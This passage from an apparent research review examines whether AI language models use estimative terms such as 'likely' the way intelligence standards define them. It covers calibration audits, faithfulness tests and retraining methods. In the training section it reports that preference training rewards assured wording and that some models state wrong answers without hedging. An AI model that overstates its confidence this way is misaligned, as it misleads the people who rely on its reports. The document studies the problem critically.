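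"Almost certainly a tank, with low confidence" would be a bad report, even though it includes both results. Hayden's near-certainty came from what he knew about Syria. The classifier's 0.99 has no similar support, because tests on summer photographs don't show how often the score is right in snow. If the developers have tested it on snow and found that 70% of such labels are correct, the system should report "likely". If they haven't tested it on snow, it should say that it has no tested likelihood for this kind of picture. The researchers' word "nonsensical" is too strong for the al-Kibar judgment but about right for the harvester label, because whatever lowers the analytic confidence in the label also removes the basis for "almost certainly".

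### What a system could compute

Software could supply much of the material for a British-style rating, though PHIA's criteria also call for judgements it can't reliably make.

| PHIA criterion | A system could compute | A person needs to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Information Base | number, age and coverage of sources; distance from training data | whether a source is lying; which gaps matter |
| Analytical Rigour | agreement among runs; effect of removing each source | whether the assumptions and alternatives are sensible |
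| Complexity & Volatility | how often and how far past estimates changed | whether events are about to break the pattern |

Source coverage is the easiest part of analytic confidence for a machine to assess. A system can count the reports it used, list their dates and show which parts of a question have no reporting. It can also flag reports with nearly identical wording, which may have a common origin. But a count of reports doesn't show whether an informant attended the meeting he describes.

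Distance from training data takes more work to measure. Developers can have a model turn each image or text into a list of numbers, with similar items getting similar lists, and then measure how far a new item's list is from those in the training data. This would probably catch the snowy harvester, but it would not catch a good inflatable decoy, which is meant to look exactly like the tanks in the training data. Agencies that buy a language model may also not know what its training data contained.

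Agreement among runs is easy to measure, but people can easily give it too much weight. Twenty runs of one model share the same training and may share the same mistake, unlike 20 analysts with different backgrounds. A model could favour the same explanation for the origin of COVID-19 every time without indicating that experienced agencies disagreed. Running several models from different companies would help somewhat, although they may have learned from much of the same text.

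A better test of an estimate's foundations is to remove one source at a time and run the analysis again. If the estimate falls from 80% to 45% without a particular intercept, it depends heavily on that intercept, which an analyst should examine closely. An AI system can repeat this for every source in minutes, which few human teams would have time to do.

Levin (2025), in *Re-envisioning and Calibrating Certainty, Probability, and Confidence in Qualitative Analytic Judgments*, proposes that analytic confidence rate only the process behind a judgement. He would score six things from 0 to 4: the information used, the methods, the size and diversity of the team, the depth of reasoning, the time spent, and the examination of alternatives. Levin, who owns an analysis firm, wants the scores to make analysts admit when they have taken shortcuts. The editor's note in the same issue describes some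 evidence that process matters, from a study of assessments by trainee analysts in the Dutch armed forces in which greater rigour went with more successful predictions.

Software could fill in a form like Levin's automatically, but the scores would mean less. A human team that develops five alternative explanations has usually spent hours arguing about them, whereas a language model can write five in seconds without seriously considering any of them. It could therefore score highly on alternatives without doing the work the score is meant to reward. Similarly, the phrase "moderate confidence" at the end of a model's answer adds no information about the evidence unless the developers have tied it to measurements like those in the table.

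A reasonable division of work is for the system to report its measurements and for an analyst to give the rating and explain it. For the armoured unit, the result might look like this (an invented example):

> The unit is likely to leave its base within a week (about 60%). Analytic confidence is low. The system used three reports, all more than ten days old, and two of them repeat the same intercept. Without that intercept, its estimate falls to 45%. The analyst adds that the unit's commander probably knows we can read these signals and may be using them to mislead us.

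## Do language models mean by these terms what people mean?

Kent asked his colleagues what odds they had meant by "a serious possibility", and researchers can ask a language model much the same question. They can give it an estimative term and ask for a probability, which tests how the model interprets the term, or give it a probability and ask for a term, which tests how it chooses terms when writing. A model could do well on one test and badly on the other.

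What a model means by a term is separate from whether its judgements are right, but *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) conflates the two. The researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4o answer science questions using terms such as "very likely", then calculated the value for each term that best predicted whether the answers were correct. The value for "very likely" was 36%, compared with 85% in human ratings, and the value for "likely" was 0%. GPT-4o can hardly take "likely" to mean "impossible". The values reflect whether its answers were correct in one test, and they can be unreliable for terms it seldom used.

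### The first comparisons with people

Early language models were barely sensitive to such terms. In *Probing neural language models for understanding of words of estimative probability*, Sileo and Moens (2022) gave models a description of a scene and two versions of a conclusion, such as "it is certain that a man takes a picture" and "it is unlikely that a man takes a picture". GPT-2, released in 2019, preferred the right version 46% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. Two human annotators averaged about 90%.

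Later models do much better. *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Tang, Shen and Kejriwal, 2024) tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, two sizes of Meta's Llama 2, and ERNIE 4.0, which the Chinese company Baidu trained mainly on Chinese text. The study put 17 terms into 15 short sentences, such as "They will probably launch before us", and asked each model how probable the event was. It compared the answers with a survey in which 123 people gave a probability for each term. The figures here are from the preprint, which has since been published in *npj Complexity*.

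GPT-4's answers differed significantly from people's for 12 of the 17 terms, and GPT-3.5's for 11. GPT-4's median matched the human median for "almost certain", "highly likely" and "about even". It was 10 points away for "probable", "unlikely", "little chance" and "we doubt", and 15 points away for "likely". GPT-3.5 was generally closer to people than GPT-4, although GPT-4 is better at most language tasks. The Llama models gave similar answers to the GPT models but were often further from the human figures.

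Individual analysts differ from one another by at least as much, but each analyst's habits affect only their own readers. A widely used model repeats the same difference in every conversation.

### Does "likely" mean 80% to a chatbot?

One of the researchers described this result in a popular article, *We studied chatbots and language and saw a huge problem* (Kejriwal, 2026). According to its headline, chatbots mean 80% when they say "likely" but people hear 65%. The article itself offers these numbers only as an example of what "might" happen.

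The preprint supports a 15-point gap for GPT-4, but not the two numbers. Sileo and Moens, who used the same survey, put the human median for "likely" at 70%, so GPT-4's median would be 85% or, much less plausibly, 55%. The headline also generalizes from one model to chatbots as a whole.

Tang and colleagues gave the models sentences that already contained "likely" and asked for a number. They didn't measure what probability the word stands for when a model chooses it. If GPT-4 did write "likely" for 85%, the term would be wrong under both official standards, since 85% is "very likely" in ICD 203 and "highly likely" on the British Yardstick.

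### Pronouns and Chinese

The researchers also tested ten sentences about a person's habits, such as taking the bus to work, once with "he" and once with "she". The pronoun made no significant difference to either GPT model's answers at the 5% level. Kejriwal writes that changing "he" to "she" often made the estimates "more rigid", but in the preprint the models' answers varied less than people's with either pronoun. The models answered these sentences somewhat differently from the neutral ones. GPT-3.5's median for "little chance", for example, differed by five points when the sentences used "he". But the subjects of the sentences had also changed, so the pronoun may not be the reason.

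Language had a larger effect. When the researchers translated the neutral sentences into Chinese, the median for "highly likely" moved by ten points in both GPT models. For "we doubt", it moved by 40 points in GPT-4 and 65 in GPT-3.5. The shift for "we doubt" may be a translation problem, because a common Chinese verb for "doubt", *huáiyí*, can also mean "suspect". ERNIE's answers in Chinese differed significantly from the human survey for 12 terms, but the survey used English terms. A fair test would compare ERNIE's answers with those of Chinese speakers reading the same sentences.

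An agency that tests a model only in English therefore can't assume that the model's terms keep their meaning in another language. Even the strongest terms can change. In Chinese, the medians for "almost certain" from GPT-4 and ERNIE were 7.5 points apart, a gap wider than the American band for that term (95–99%).

### Nineteen models and a round trip

Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, report closer agreement between models and people. They gave 19 models eleven terms without a surrounding sentence. The models included several versions of OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude, and some small models that anyone can download. In the forced-number condition, the model had to reply with only a whole number from 0 to 100. In the explanation condition, it also had to give a reason in three or four sentences. Each model answered ten times per term in each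 condition. The human averages used for comparison came from a 1990 review of 20 studies.

When required to give numbers, the models on average ranked the terms in the same order as people did, and their averages were close to the human ones for most terms. The largest gap was for "possible", which averaged about 51% for the models and 37% for people. The models also disagreed with one another most about this word. People tend to put it either near zero or near 50%, which somewhat supports Kent's decision not to assign it odds.

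The models' numbers were also slightly higher than people's across the ordinary terms. The human averages for "likely" and "unlikely" add up to 85, and the models' add up to about 96, a gap of around five points per term. The gap may be a little larger for negative terms like "unlikely", but the evidence for this is weak.

Asking for an explanation made most models' answers more consistent across attempts, but it did not remove the upward shift and made the models differ more from one another. It also caused some strange errors. The small model GPT-5.4-nano put "impossible" near 0% on some attempts, at 50% on others and once at 90%. Another, gpt-oss-20b, sometimes put "almost certain" at 1%, because it was estimating how often the prompt's wording would occur in ordinary text.

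The researchers then tested whether each model was consistent. They gave it a number, asked for the word or phrase that best described that probability, and in a separate query asked what number the phrase stood for. If a model turns 30% into "unlikely" and then "unlikely" into 20%, the round-trip error is ten percentage points. They used 30 random numbers and repeated the test five times for each.

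A model that returns only a few different numbers can't recover every starting point, so some error is unavoidable. If it returns *k* evenly spaced numbers, each covers a range 100/*k* points wide. A random starting point in that range is on average a quarter of the width from the middle, so the lowest possible average error is 25/*k* points. A model that always returns 50 has an average error of 25 points.

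| Model | Average round-trip error (points) | Lowest possible error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 4.5 | 1.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.6 | 1.7 |
| GPT-4o | 7.1 | 1.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.0 | 1.8 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 26.8 | 2.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 27.0 | 3.1 |

The best models did well. GPT-5.5, using phrases it chose itself, did about as well as someone who applied the ICD 203 bands perfectly and read each term as the middle of its band. That person's average error would be about 4.7 points for probabilities between 1% and 99%. Four of the smaller models did worse than they would have by always answering 50, and the researchers could not distinguish Mistral-7B's results from chance.

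A low round-trip error shows only that a model is consistent. A model that wrote "unlikely" for 80% and then read "unlikely" back as 80% would have a small error but would badly mislead its readers. The models also read back only their own phrases. When one company's model summarises a report that another company's model wrote, differences between the models could add to the error.

### Why the two studies disagree

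It's tempting to conclude that models have improved since GPT-4, but the two studies differ in too many ways to show this.

| | Tang and colleagues | Petridis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 5, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | 19, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 |
| Terms | 17 | 11, including "impossible" and "certain" |
| Question | how probable is the event in this sentence? | what number does this term stand for? |
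| Human figures | one survey of 123 people | averages from 20 older studies |
| Main comparison | each model and term separately | average of all the models |

Some of the closer agreement comes from the prompt. Petridis and colleagues told the models that 0 meant an event would definitely not happen, 50 that it was as likely as not, and 100 that it definitely would. This almost supplies the answers for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain", the three terms on which models and people agreed best. Averaging 19 models also contributes to the agreement, because high and low answers can cancel out.

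The studies also describe similar differences in different ways. Tang and colleagues counted a five-point difference between GPT-3.5 and people on "probable" as a divergence because it was statistically significant. A difference of about that size still counts as close tracking when two curves are compared over the whole scale. Finding out whether newer models are closer to people would require giving old and new models the same prompts and comparing them with the same human figures.

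### When the model has its own view of the claim

The sentences in the earlier study may also have affected the answers. When a model is asked how probable it is that a museum "probably" gets crowded at weekends, its answer may depend on what it has learned about museums as well as on the word "probably".

Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, compared how models and people interpret 14 uncertainty terms. They used sentences of the form "Sonia believes it is unlikely that it will rain today" and asked what probability Sonia had in mind. When the statements were impossible to check, such as one about how many pets someone's boss has, seven of the ten models interpreted the terms much as the 94 human participants did. When the statements were true or false answers to easy trivia questions, the models tended to give the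 same term a higher probability if the statement was true, even though the question was about the speaker's opinion. People did this much less.

The same thing can happen in summaries. In June 2024 the researchers asked ChatGPT to write headlines for two almost identical passages, each saying that scientists believed a claim to be "probable". For the claim that human activity is the main driver of climate change, ChatGPT wrote that scientists "conclude" it. For the claim that early vaccination increases the risk of autism, it wrote that a study "suggests" a "possible link".

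Many readers would prefer those headlines, since the first claim is well established and the second is false. But a summary of intelligence has to preserve the analyst's judgement, even when it contradicts received opinion. If an analyst writes that a surprise attack is "likely" and training has inclined the model to the opposite view, the summary could weaken the warning without anyone noticing.

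### Can a model keep to a prescribed scale?

A standard could make these differences matter less by telling the model what each term means. Searches of the preprint literature found no test of whether a model told to use ICD 203 or the Yardstick keeps to their probability bands, but a few studies test something similar.

*Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) is the closest test of this question. It gave nine models sets of 100 simulated probability estimates for events such as floods or cancer. For each set, the models chose one of seven likelihood terms, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", without being given definitions. GPT-5.4 always chose the same term for the same input, and its terms rose almost perfectly in step with the probabilities. Measured against published ranges for the terms, including those of the Intergovernmental Panel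 on Climate Change (IPCC), its choices were off by eight points on average. Most of the other models, nearly all of them small, were off by 24 to 41 points. Telling the models the exact likelihood did not help, so their difficulty was in choosing the term.

Most of the errors were terms that were too strong, which is the opposite of what the reading tests would suggest. A model that reads "unlikely" as a higher probability than people do should choose terms that sound too weak, if it writes the same way. The two studies don't contradict each other, because they used different models and different human figures, but they show that a reading test is a poor substitute for a writing test.

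The models also had to rate how certain each estimate was, on a scale from "completely uncertain" to "completely certain". This is closer to analytic confidence, and even GPT-5.4 did poorly. The models mostly chose "somewhat certain" or "somewhat uncertain", much as American analysts default to "moderate". These choices may have been partly reasonable, because nobody had defined the terms and even the least certain estimates were fairly narrow, with a standard deviation of at most about seven points.

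In a second experiment, Tang and colleagues gave GPT-4 raw data instead of probabilities. GPT-4 did better than chance but was often inconsistent. One question listed the heights of 20 specimens, 12 of them below 99, and asked how likely the next one was to be below 99. The researchers marked "maybe" as the correct answer for 60%, using bands that GPT-4 had not seen. ICD 203, the American standard, calls 60% "likely", so a model that followed it would have been marked wrong.

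*Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (2026) gave models a scale that defined terms by ranges, such as 66–84% for "likely", but the models had to answer with a number, so the study doesn't show whether they would have used the terms correctly.

A proper test would have three parts:

| Part | What the model receives | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Conversion | a probability to report | the term whose band contains it |
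| Evidence | records that imply a probability | the term for the calculated probability |
| Reading | a judgement written to the standard | a probability inside the band |

For conversion, the testers could use every whole percentage from 1% to 99%, ten subjects and both countries' standards. They should run each case twice, once with only the name of the standard in the prompt and once with the full table. That makes 3,960 short answers per model, which are easy to collect. The first version would show whether the model has learned the bands from its training data, and the second whether it follows them when they are in the prompt. Probabilities such as 42%, for which the two standards prescribe different terms, would show whether a model mixes up the standards. Testers would have to supply a rule for percentages that fall on a boundary or in a gap between bands, or leave those cases out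 of the score.

A lookup table would get every conversion right, so the other two parts of the test matter more. In the evidence part, the model might read that a unit left its base after 12 of 20 refuellings, then judge whether it will leave after the next one. Testers could then present the same counts for ambushes or ceasefires. If the model chose a different term, the subject would be influencing its choice. Testers should also ask for full reports with ten or more judgements, because a model that uses only the listed terms in a one-line answer may go back to "may well" by the third page.

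The reading part should include judgements about claims that the model would otherwise rate as true or false, as Belem and colleagues did. If the prompt defines "unlikely" as 20–45% but the model still answers 5% whenever it has learned that the claim is false, the definition was not enough.

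## Is a model right as often as its words imply?

A standard can define "very likely", but it can't ensure that the speaker's estimates are accurate. A model could follow ICD 203 perfectly, writing "very likely" whenever its estimate is 85%, and still mislead its readers if only half of those statements come true.

Calibration tests compare a model's confidence wording with outcomes, while faithfulness tests compare it with the model's own uncertainty. A model can pass one and fail the other. If a model names the same wrong capital in 20 out of 20 attempts and calls the answer "almost certain", its wording is faithful but the answer is wrong. If a model calls every answer "likely" and 70% are right, its wording is calibrated but not faithful, because it uses the same word for answers it gives every time and answers it gives half the time.

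### Auditing one term at a time

To test a term's calibration, testers collect statements in which the model used it, each specific enough to check by a set date. Someone who can't see the term then judges whether each statement proved true, so that the wording doesn't influence the judgment. The testers then compare the share that proved true with the term's band.

Suppose a model called 200 statements "very likely" and 140 of them (70%) proved true. On the American scale, "very likely" means 80–95%. Chance probably doesn't explain the shortfall, because the 95% confidence interval around that result runs from about 63% to 76%. A probability of 70% is "likely" on both the American and British scales.

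The error removes most of the statements' value to readers. A reader who takes "very likely" as the middle of its band, 87.5%, has an expected Brier score of 0.241 on these statements, barely better than the 0.25 they would get by answering 50% every time. A reader who saw "likely" and assumed its midpoint, 67.5%, would have an expected score of 0.211.

A full audit does this for every term the model uses. The figures below are invented, apart from the bands.

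| Model's term | ICD 203 band | Statements | Proved true | Term that fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| almost certain | 95–99% | 300 | 264 (88%) | very likely |
| very likely | 80–95% | 200 | 140 (70%) | likely |
| likely | 55–80% | 150 | 93 (62%) | likely |
| unlikely | 20–45% | 100 | 33 (33%) | unlikely |

The easiest fix is to relabel the output. A few lines of software replace "almost certain" with "very likely" and "very likely" with "likely", and the statements under each term then come true at a rate within that term's band. This doesn't change the model, so it works even for one that an agency rents from a company. But "likely" now covers 350 statements, and readers can no longer tell the group that comes true 70% of the time from the group that comes true 62% of the time. No statement is labeled "almost certain" any more, even if some of the 300 that had that label deserved it.

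Relabelling can also fail when the overall figure mixes different subjects. The 200 "very likely" statements might include 100 about geography, 96 of them true, and 100 about troop movements, 44 of them true. "Likely" would be wrong for both groups, since the geography statements should be labelled "almost certain" and the troop-movement statements "unlikely". Developers therefore need a separate audit for each kind of question. They also need new audits whenever the model changes.

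Duan and colleagues in effect automated this repair by fitting values to models' terms, using 300 questions from each dataset. The fitted values helped most on school mathematics, where human values for GPT-4o's terms gave a right answer stronger wording than a wrong one only about 41% of the time, which is worse than chance. With the fitted values, the figure rose to about 60%. That is still a weak signal, because relabelling can't separate right answers from wrong ones if the model used the same words for both.

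Labels that sound equally confident can also differ in how often they are right. *Clustering Zero-Shot Uncertainty Estimations to Assess LLM Response Accuracy for Yes/No Q&A* (Franck, Vennos and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4 on 9,427 yes-or-no questions. A second model turned each reply into probabilities, and an algorithm sorted the replies into groups, which the researchers named. Replies in the "Probably Yes" group were right 88% of the time, and those in the "Probably No" group were right 77% of the time. Under ICD 203, the first group would be "very likely" to be right and the second only "likely".

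The other fix is to retrain the model so that its wording changes. That costs much more, and whether it is worth the money depends on how far current models' accuracy is from what their words imply, and why.

### How well current models judge their own answers

Most of the evidence is about confidence stated as a number, because a number can be scored without first deciding what it means. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson et al., 2025) reviewed 53 publications and found that 61% of the methods used numbers, while only 19% worked confidence terms naturally into the answer. The numerical results are still relevant to confidence stated in words, because putting a wrong number into words doesn't correct it.

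*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent failure. The researchers asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 unsolved problems in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it had at least a 50% chance of solving, and to give a probability for each. The model worked on them for almost three weeks. After the researchers removed problems that were already solved or badly posed, 87 remained. The model had given these an average probability of 62%, but it solved nine, or 10%.

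| Stated probability | Problems | Average stated | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 53% | 5% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62% | 5% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72% | 18% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 83% | 38% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90% | 0% |

The Brier score was 0.351, so the model would have done better by giving every problem 50%. It solved 4 of the 17 problems to which it gave 75% or more, and only 5 of the other 70. A mathematician could therefore use its numbers to decide which problems to try first, but not as reliable estimates of the chance of success.

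The design probably made the model look worse than it would on an ordinary set of problems. The model chose its own problems because its estimates for them were high, and choosing this way picks many problems whose estimates are too high. Research mathematics is also an extreme test.

The gap is smaller on questions with known answers. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol gave nearly all its answers a score between 90 and 100, averaging about 98, and was right about 82% of the time. In American terms, its scores meant "almost certain", but its accuracy was only in the "very likely" range. Relabelling the answers "very likely" would correct that, but nearly all of them would then have the same term, and a reader couldn't tell which ones to check. Anthropic's Fable 5 spread its scores more widely. It was close to calibrated on the plain version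 of the test and mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried.

Language models are therefore not always overconfident. In *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four kinds of question: spatial reasoning, exact calculation, the wording of well-known books, and facts that a model could hardly know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. The benchmark tested 15 models on 200 private multiple-choice questions. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, each with a Brier score of 0.103. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105.

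Five of the models scored worse than 0.1875, the expected score for guessing at random among four options with 25% confidence each time. The researchers treat this as a sign of poor calibration, but the Brier score also depends on how often a model is right. A model that is right on 70% of questions and always states 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, yet it scores 0.21, which is also worse than 0.1875. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's score of 0.367 is clearer evidence of poor calibration, because a calibrated model's expected score is never worse than 0.25. Flash-Lite was also one of Google's newer models at the time, so an agency can't assume that an update will improve calibration.

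### Forecasts of the kind analysts make

Many intelligence judgements concern the future, so questions with known answers are only a partial guide to intelligence work. *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026) tested forecasts of football matches and found no general overconfidence. The probabilities that seven model versions gave for a home win, a draw or an away win broadly matched the results, with no consistent bias. The models also rated their own forecasts. Their picks were correct 50% of the time in the lowest-rated group and 73% in the highest-rated group, although the ratings could not be read as probabilities.

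*FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026) followed four AI agents through the tournament's 104 matches. All four were underconfident, meaning their top picks won more often than their stated probabilities implied. Their calibration error, the average gap between stated probability and observed frequency, ranged from about 7 to 12 percentage points. Favourites also did better than the betting odds implied, so some of the apparent underconfidence may be due to an unusual tournament.

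Football suits this kind of forecasting because teams have long records, bookmakers publish odds, and the result is known within hours. Political questions have fewer of these advantages, and models have done worse on them, though in older tests. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) cites a 2025 test on 300 questions from Kalshi, a prediction market, in which leading models were systematically overconfident and mostly did worse than someone who quoted the base rate. Expert forecasters also beat the leading models of that time on ForecastBench, an ongoing test on unresolved questions. Newer models may have closed some of this gap, but the football results can't show whether they have.

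*When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) describes another weakness, found in a 2025 study. Models revised their forecasts too little and inconsistently when new evidence arrived. A warning tool with this weakness could keep rating an attack "unlikely" while reports of one accumulated. An audit that checks each forecast only once would miss the problem, so testers should also check how estimates change as evidence arrives.

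If testers use past events, the outcomes may be in the model's training data, which would make its forecasts look better than they are. Telling the model to ignore the outcomes does not reliably solve this. The safe method is to ask about events that have not happened yet and wait for the results. For political questions this can take months, and the model may be out of date by then.

### Do the words match the model's own uncertainty?

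A test of faithful expression needs no outcomes, which makes it attractive for intelligence work, where the truth may take years to emerge. The usual procedure comes from Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* It has three steps:

1. Take the model's answer and estimate how probable a reader would think it, judging only by the wording. This is its decisiveness, *d*.
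2. Ask the same question 20 more times and find the share of answers that do not contradict the first. This is the model's agreement with itself, *c*.
3. Calculate faithfulness as 1 − |*d* − *c*|.

If the wording suggests 85% but 9 of the 20 new answers contradict the first, *d* is 0.85, *c* is 0.55 and the faithfulness is 0.70. Another language model made these judgements, and the researchers compared samples of them with human judgements. They averaged the results so that every level of agreement counted equally. On that measure, a model that always sounds certain scores 0.5.

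The five models tested, from OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini families, scored between 0.52 and 0.57 with an ordinary prompt. None hedged, even on questions where their answers kept changing. When prompted to express uncertainty, the best score rose to 0.70, but most stayed below 0.6. The models added hedges, but often to answers they gave consistently, and they stated some unstable answers firmly.

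One objection to this test is that it assumes the model's terms have their usual human meanings. A model might use "perhaps" for answers it nearly always repeats, and a reader who knew this could still learn from the word. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, applied this more lenient standard to 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, using 11 sets of questions. They measured agreement with a procedure from *MetaFaith* (2025), a successor to Yona's work that works better for answers containing several claims. They calculated the average agreement for each term and checked whether it stayed the same.

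The relabelling held up fairly well on new questions from the same set, but less well on questions from a different set. GPT-5's average error rose from 11 to 26 percentage points, which is more than the full width of the American band for "likely". Gemini 3.1 Pro's error rose only from 8 to 12 points, but the agreement behind its terms hardly differed from one term to another, which left little room for error, and the order of its terms changed considerably between sets. These results confirm that a table of values that works for one subject may mislead in another.

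The numbers a model writes can also differ from its internal probabilities. In *Out of the Black Box*, Chen, Didisheim and Somoza (2026) had GPT-4o classify 100,000 news items as good or bad for a company's share price. They ranked the predictions by the probability the model gave the token for its chosen answer. The top fifth were right about 65% of the time and the bottom fifth about 51%. The confidence score the model wrote when asked was less useful. In a related trading test, keeping only predictions with high token probabilities improved returns, but keeping only those with high written scores did not.

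The written score also depended on an irrelevant factor, which answer the model happened to choose. When the researchers repeated the same news item, the model wrote a score about three points higher after choosing "A" than after choosing "B". A model writes its score after its answer, so the score partly reflects that answer and not only the evidence.

### How training can favour assured wording

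Developers usually train an assistant in several stages. It first learns to predict text, then learns from examples how to follow instructions. Later, people compare pairs of answers, and a second program, the reward model, learns to predict which answer they will prefer. The developers then adjust the assistant so that the reward model scores its answers higher.

This last stage can penalise honest hedging. Suppose a rater sees "The bridge opened in 1932" and "I think the bridge opened in 1932, but I'm not sure", and has no time to look it up. The first answer seems more helpful, but the second is better if the date is wrong, and the rater doesn't know whether it is. After many such choices, the reward model learns to score hedged answers lower, whether or not the hedge was justified.

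Reward models appear to have learned this. According to Ulmer and colleagues, Zhou and others found in 2024 that plain statements earned higher scores than statements with emphatic words such as "certainly", and that hedged statements earned negative scores. Such scoring therefore pushes models towards plain statements more than emphatic ones, which fits the complete lack of hedges in Yona's first experiment. Ulmer and colleagues also describe a March 2025 test of chatbots in which ChatGPT misidentified news articles 67% of the time but hedged in only 7.5% of its responses.

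In a 2023 study that the same review cites, preference training made models' token probabilities less calibrated but the confidence numbers they wrote more calibrated. Asking a model for a number may therefore recover some of the uncertainty that a plain answer leaves out. Earlier training stages also contribute to the problem. In three of the four collections of training examples that the review examined, emphatic phrases outnumbered hedging ones, although many phrases were hard to classify.

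Wording also changes with the situation a prompt describes. Ulmer and colleagues asked six commercial models 250 trivia questions while assigning them various roles, such as an employee trying to impress a boss. The models almost always expressed uncertainty when playing citizens addressing a monarch, but most did so less often in a neutral setting. Calibration varied drastically between roles, even though the questions were the same. A model told it is briefing a general may hedge differently than it did in a laboratory test, so an audit should use the finished tool's exact instructions.

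### Retraining a model to choose its words

If training helped cause the problem, more training may fix it. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) presents a method for further training a finished model so that its hedges match how much its answers vary when it is asked the same question repeatedly. The method is designed to leave the answers unchanged, which limits the risk of making the model less accurate. But a model that gives the same false answer every time will learn to state it firmly.

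Other researchers train models based on what a reader will infer from their answers. In the approach Ulmer and colleagues attribute to Band and others (2024), one model writes an answer, a second model acts as the listener, and the writer is rewarded based on how the listener interprets the answer. A simple version could reward the writer for lowering the listener's Brier score. For claims that come true 70% of the time, a listener that reads "very likely" as 87.5% gets a higher (worse) Brier score than one that reads "likely" as 67.5%, as in the audit above. The writer would therefore learn to use "likely" for such claims.

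This approach addresses the purpose of the words because it scores what the listener understands from them. But it depends on a listener that interprets words as people do. A model trained with one artificial listener may learn how that listener interprets them rather than how a commander would.

A third option is to train models with the terms from the start. *It's All Training* (2026) describes models that learned from artificial text in which symbols marked individual claims as confident or uncertain. In models with about 350 million parameters (adjustable numbers) or more, which is small by current standards, answers contained a lower share of true claims when they followed reasoning with mostly "uncertain" symbols. The symbols gave no information about accuracy in the smallest model, which had 56 million parameters.

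These methods require access to the model's parameters, suitable training material and computing time. An agency that rents a model usually cannot access its parameters and depends on the supplier. Retraining may also change the model's behaviour in other areas, so the agency would have to repeat the whole audit. Relabelling is the better first step when a term misses its band by a consistent amount. Retraining makes more sense when the model uses the same term for strong and weak answers, because relabelling cannot separate them.

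### Tying phrases to probabilities

Both repairs need a way to represent what a phrase means. A single number is convenient but discards the disagreement among readers. "About even" and "possible" may both average 50%, even though nearly everyone places "about even" close to 50% and readings of "possible" range from 10% to 90%. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) used average ratings and acknowledges this weakness, citing a 2024 project that learned a whole distribution for each of 16 hedging terms.

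*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) uses a beta distribution to describe the probabilities that a phrase conveys, not how much evidence an analyst has. "About even" might be Beta(50, 50), with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, and "possible" might be Beta(2, 2), with a standard deviation of 22. A program that has to report a well-tested 50% can then choose "about even" over "possible". It could not make that choice from a table of averages, because both phrases average 50%. The bands in ICD 203 are a rough version of the same idea, since each one allows a range of values, but they give the intended meaning of each phrase, not how readers interpret it.

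The same work uses these curves to reword a finished answer so that its phrases match a separate estimate of the model's uncertainty. This avoids retraining and produced better-calibrated answers than prompting alone, but it depends on the accuracy of the estimate. The most reliable estimate came from asking the model the same question repeatedly, which multiplies the computation needed for every answer.

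*Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (Dixon, 2026) starts with the probabilities of all the phrases a model could have written, instead of the words it happens to write. In the paper's example, a model reading a patient's record gives "urgent review" a probability of 45% and "immediate escalation" 15%. After a harmless rewording of the prompt, the probabilities become 20% and 40%. The most probable phrase has changed, but both phrases mean that the case is urgent, and their combined probability is still 60%.

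Dixon's method therefore fixes a short list of possible states in advance and assigns phrases to each one. It adds up the probabilities of each state's phrases and keeps a separate total for phrases that fit none. These totals are probabilities of words, so a final step uses cases with known answers to convert them into probabilities of the states. In the example, a 60% probability of urgent wording might become a 51% probability that the case is urgent.

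He compared this with simply asking the model for probabilities, using 200 short market commentaries and four states such as "risk-on" (favourable to shares). The state chosen using the phrase probabilities matched a manually checked reading of the evidence 88.5% of the time, compared with 81.5% for the written probabilities. The test did not measure whether these states matched what markets did next. In a second experiment, on artificial cases with exactly known probabilities, two small OpenAI models came close to the correct figures. Ranges meant to contain the answer 90% of the time did so in 94% and 90% of new cases.

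Before the final step, however, the spread of the phrase probabilities was almost unrelated to the true uncertainty. Developers who read token probabilities directly as likelihoods could therefore be badly wrong. Paraphrasing the prompt had little effect on the results, but reordering the evidence changed them, which would matter for a tool that reads reports as they arrive.

For the armoured unit, the states could be "leaves within a week", "stays" and "not enough information". The developers would need past cases to calibrate the totals and access to the model's token probabilities. When too much of the probability falls on phrases outside the list, Dixon would have the system decline to estimate or ask for human review. The method suits a tool that answers the same question every day, but the developers of a general assistant can't list the states in advance because they don't know what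 users will ask.

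## How do people act on uncertainty that an AI expresses?

Even if a model's uncertainty terms match its accuracy, they don't help people who ignore them. Someone who reads "I'm not sure" in an assistant's answer may check the answer, accept it anyway, or stop using the assistant. Researchers study these reactions by asking people to make decisions with an AI's advice and varying how the advice expresses uncertainty.

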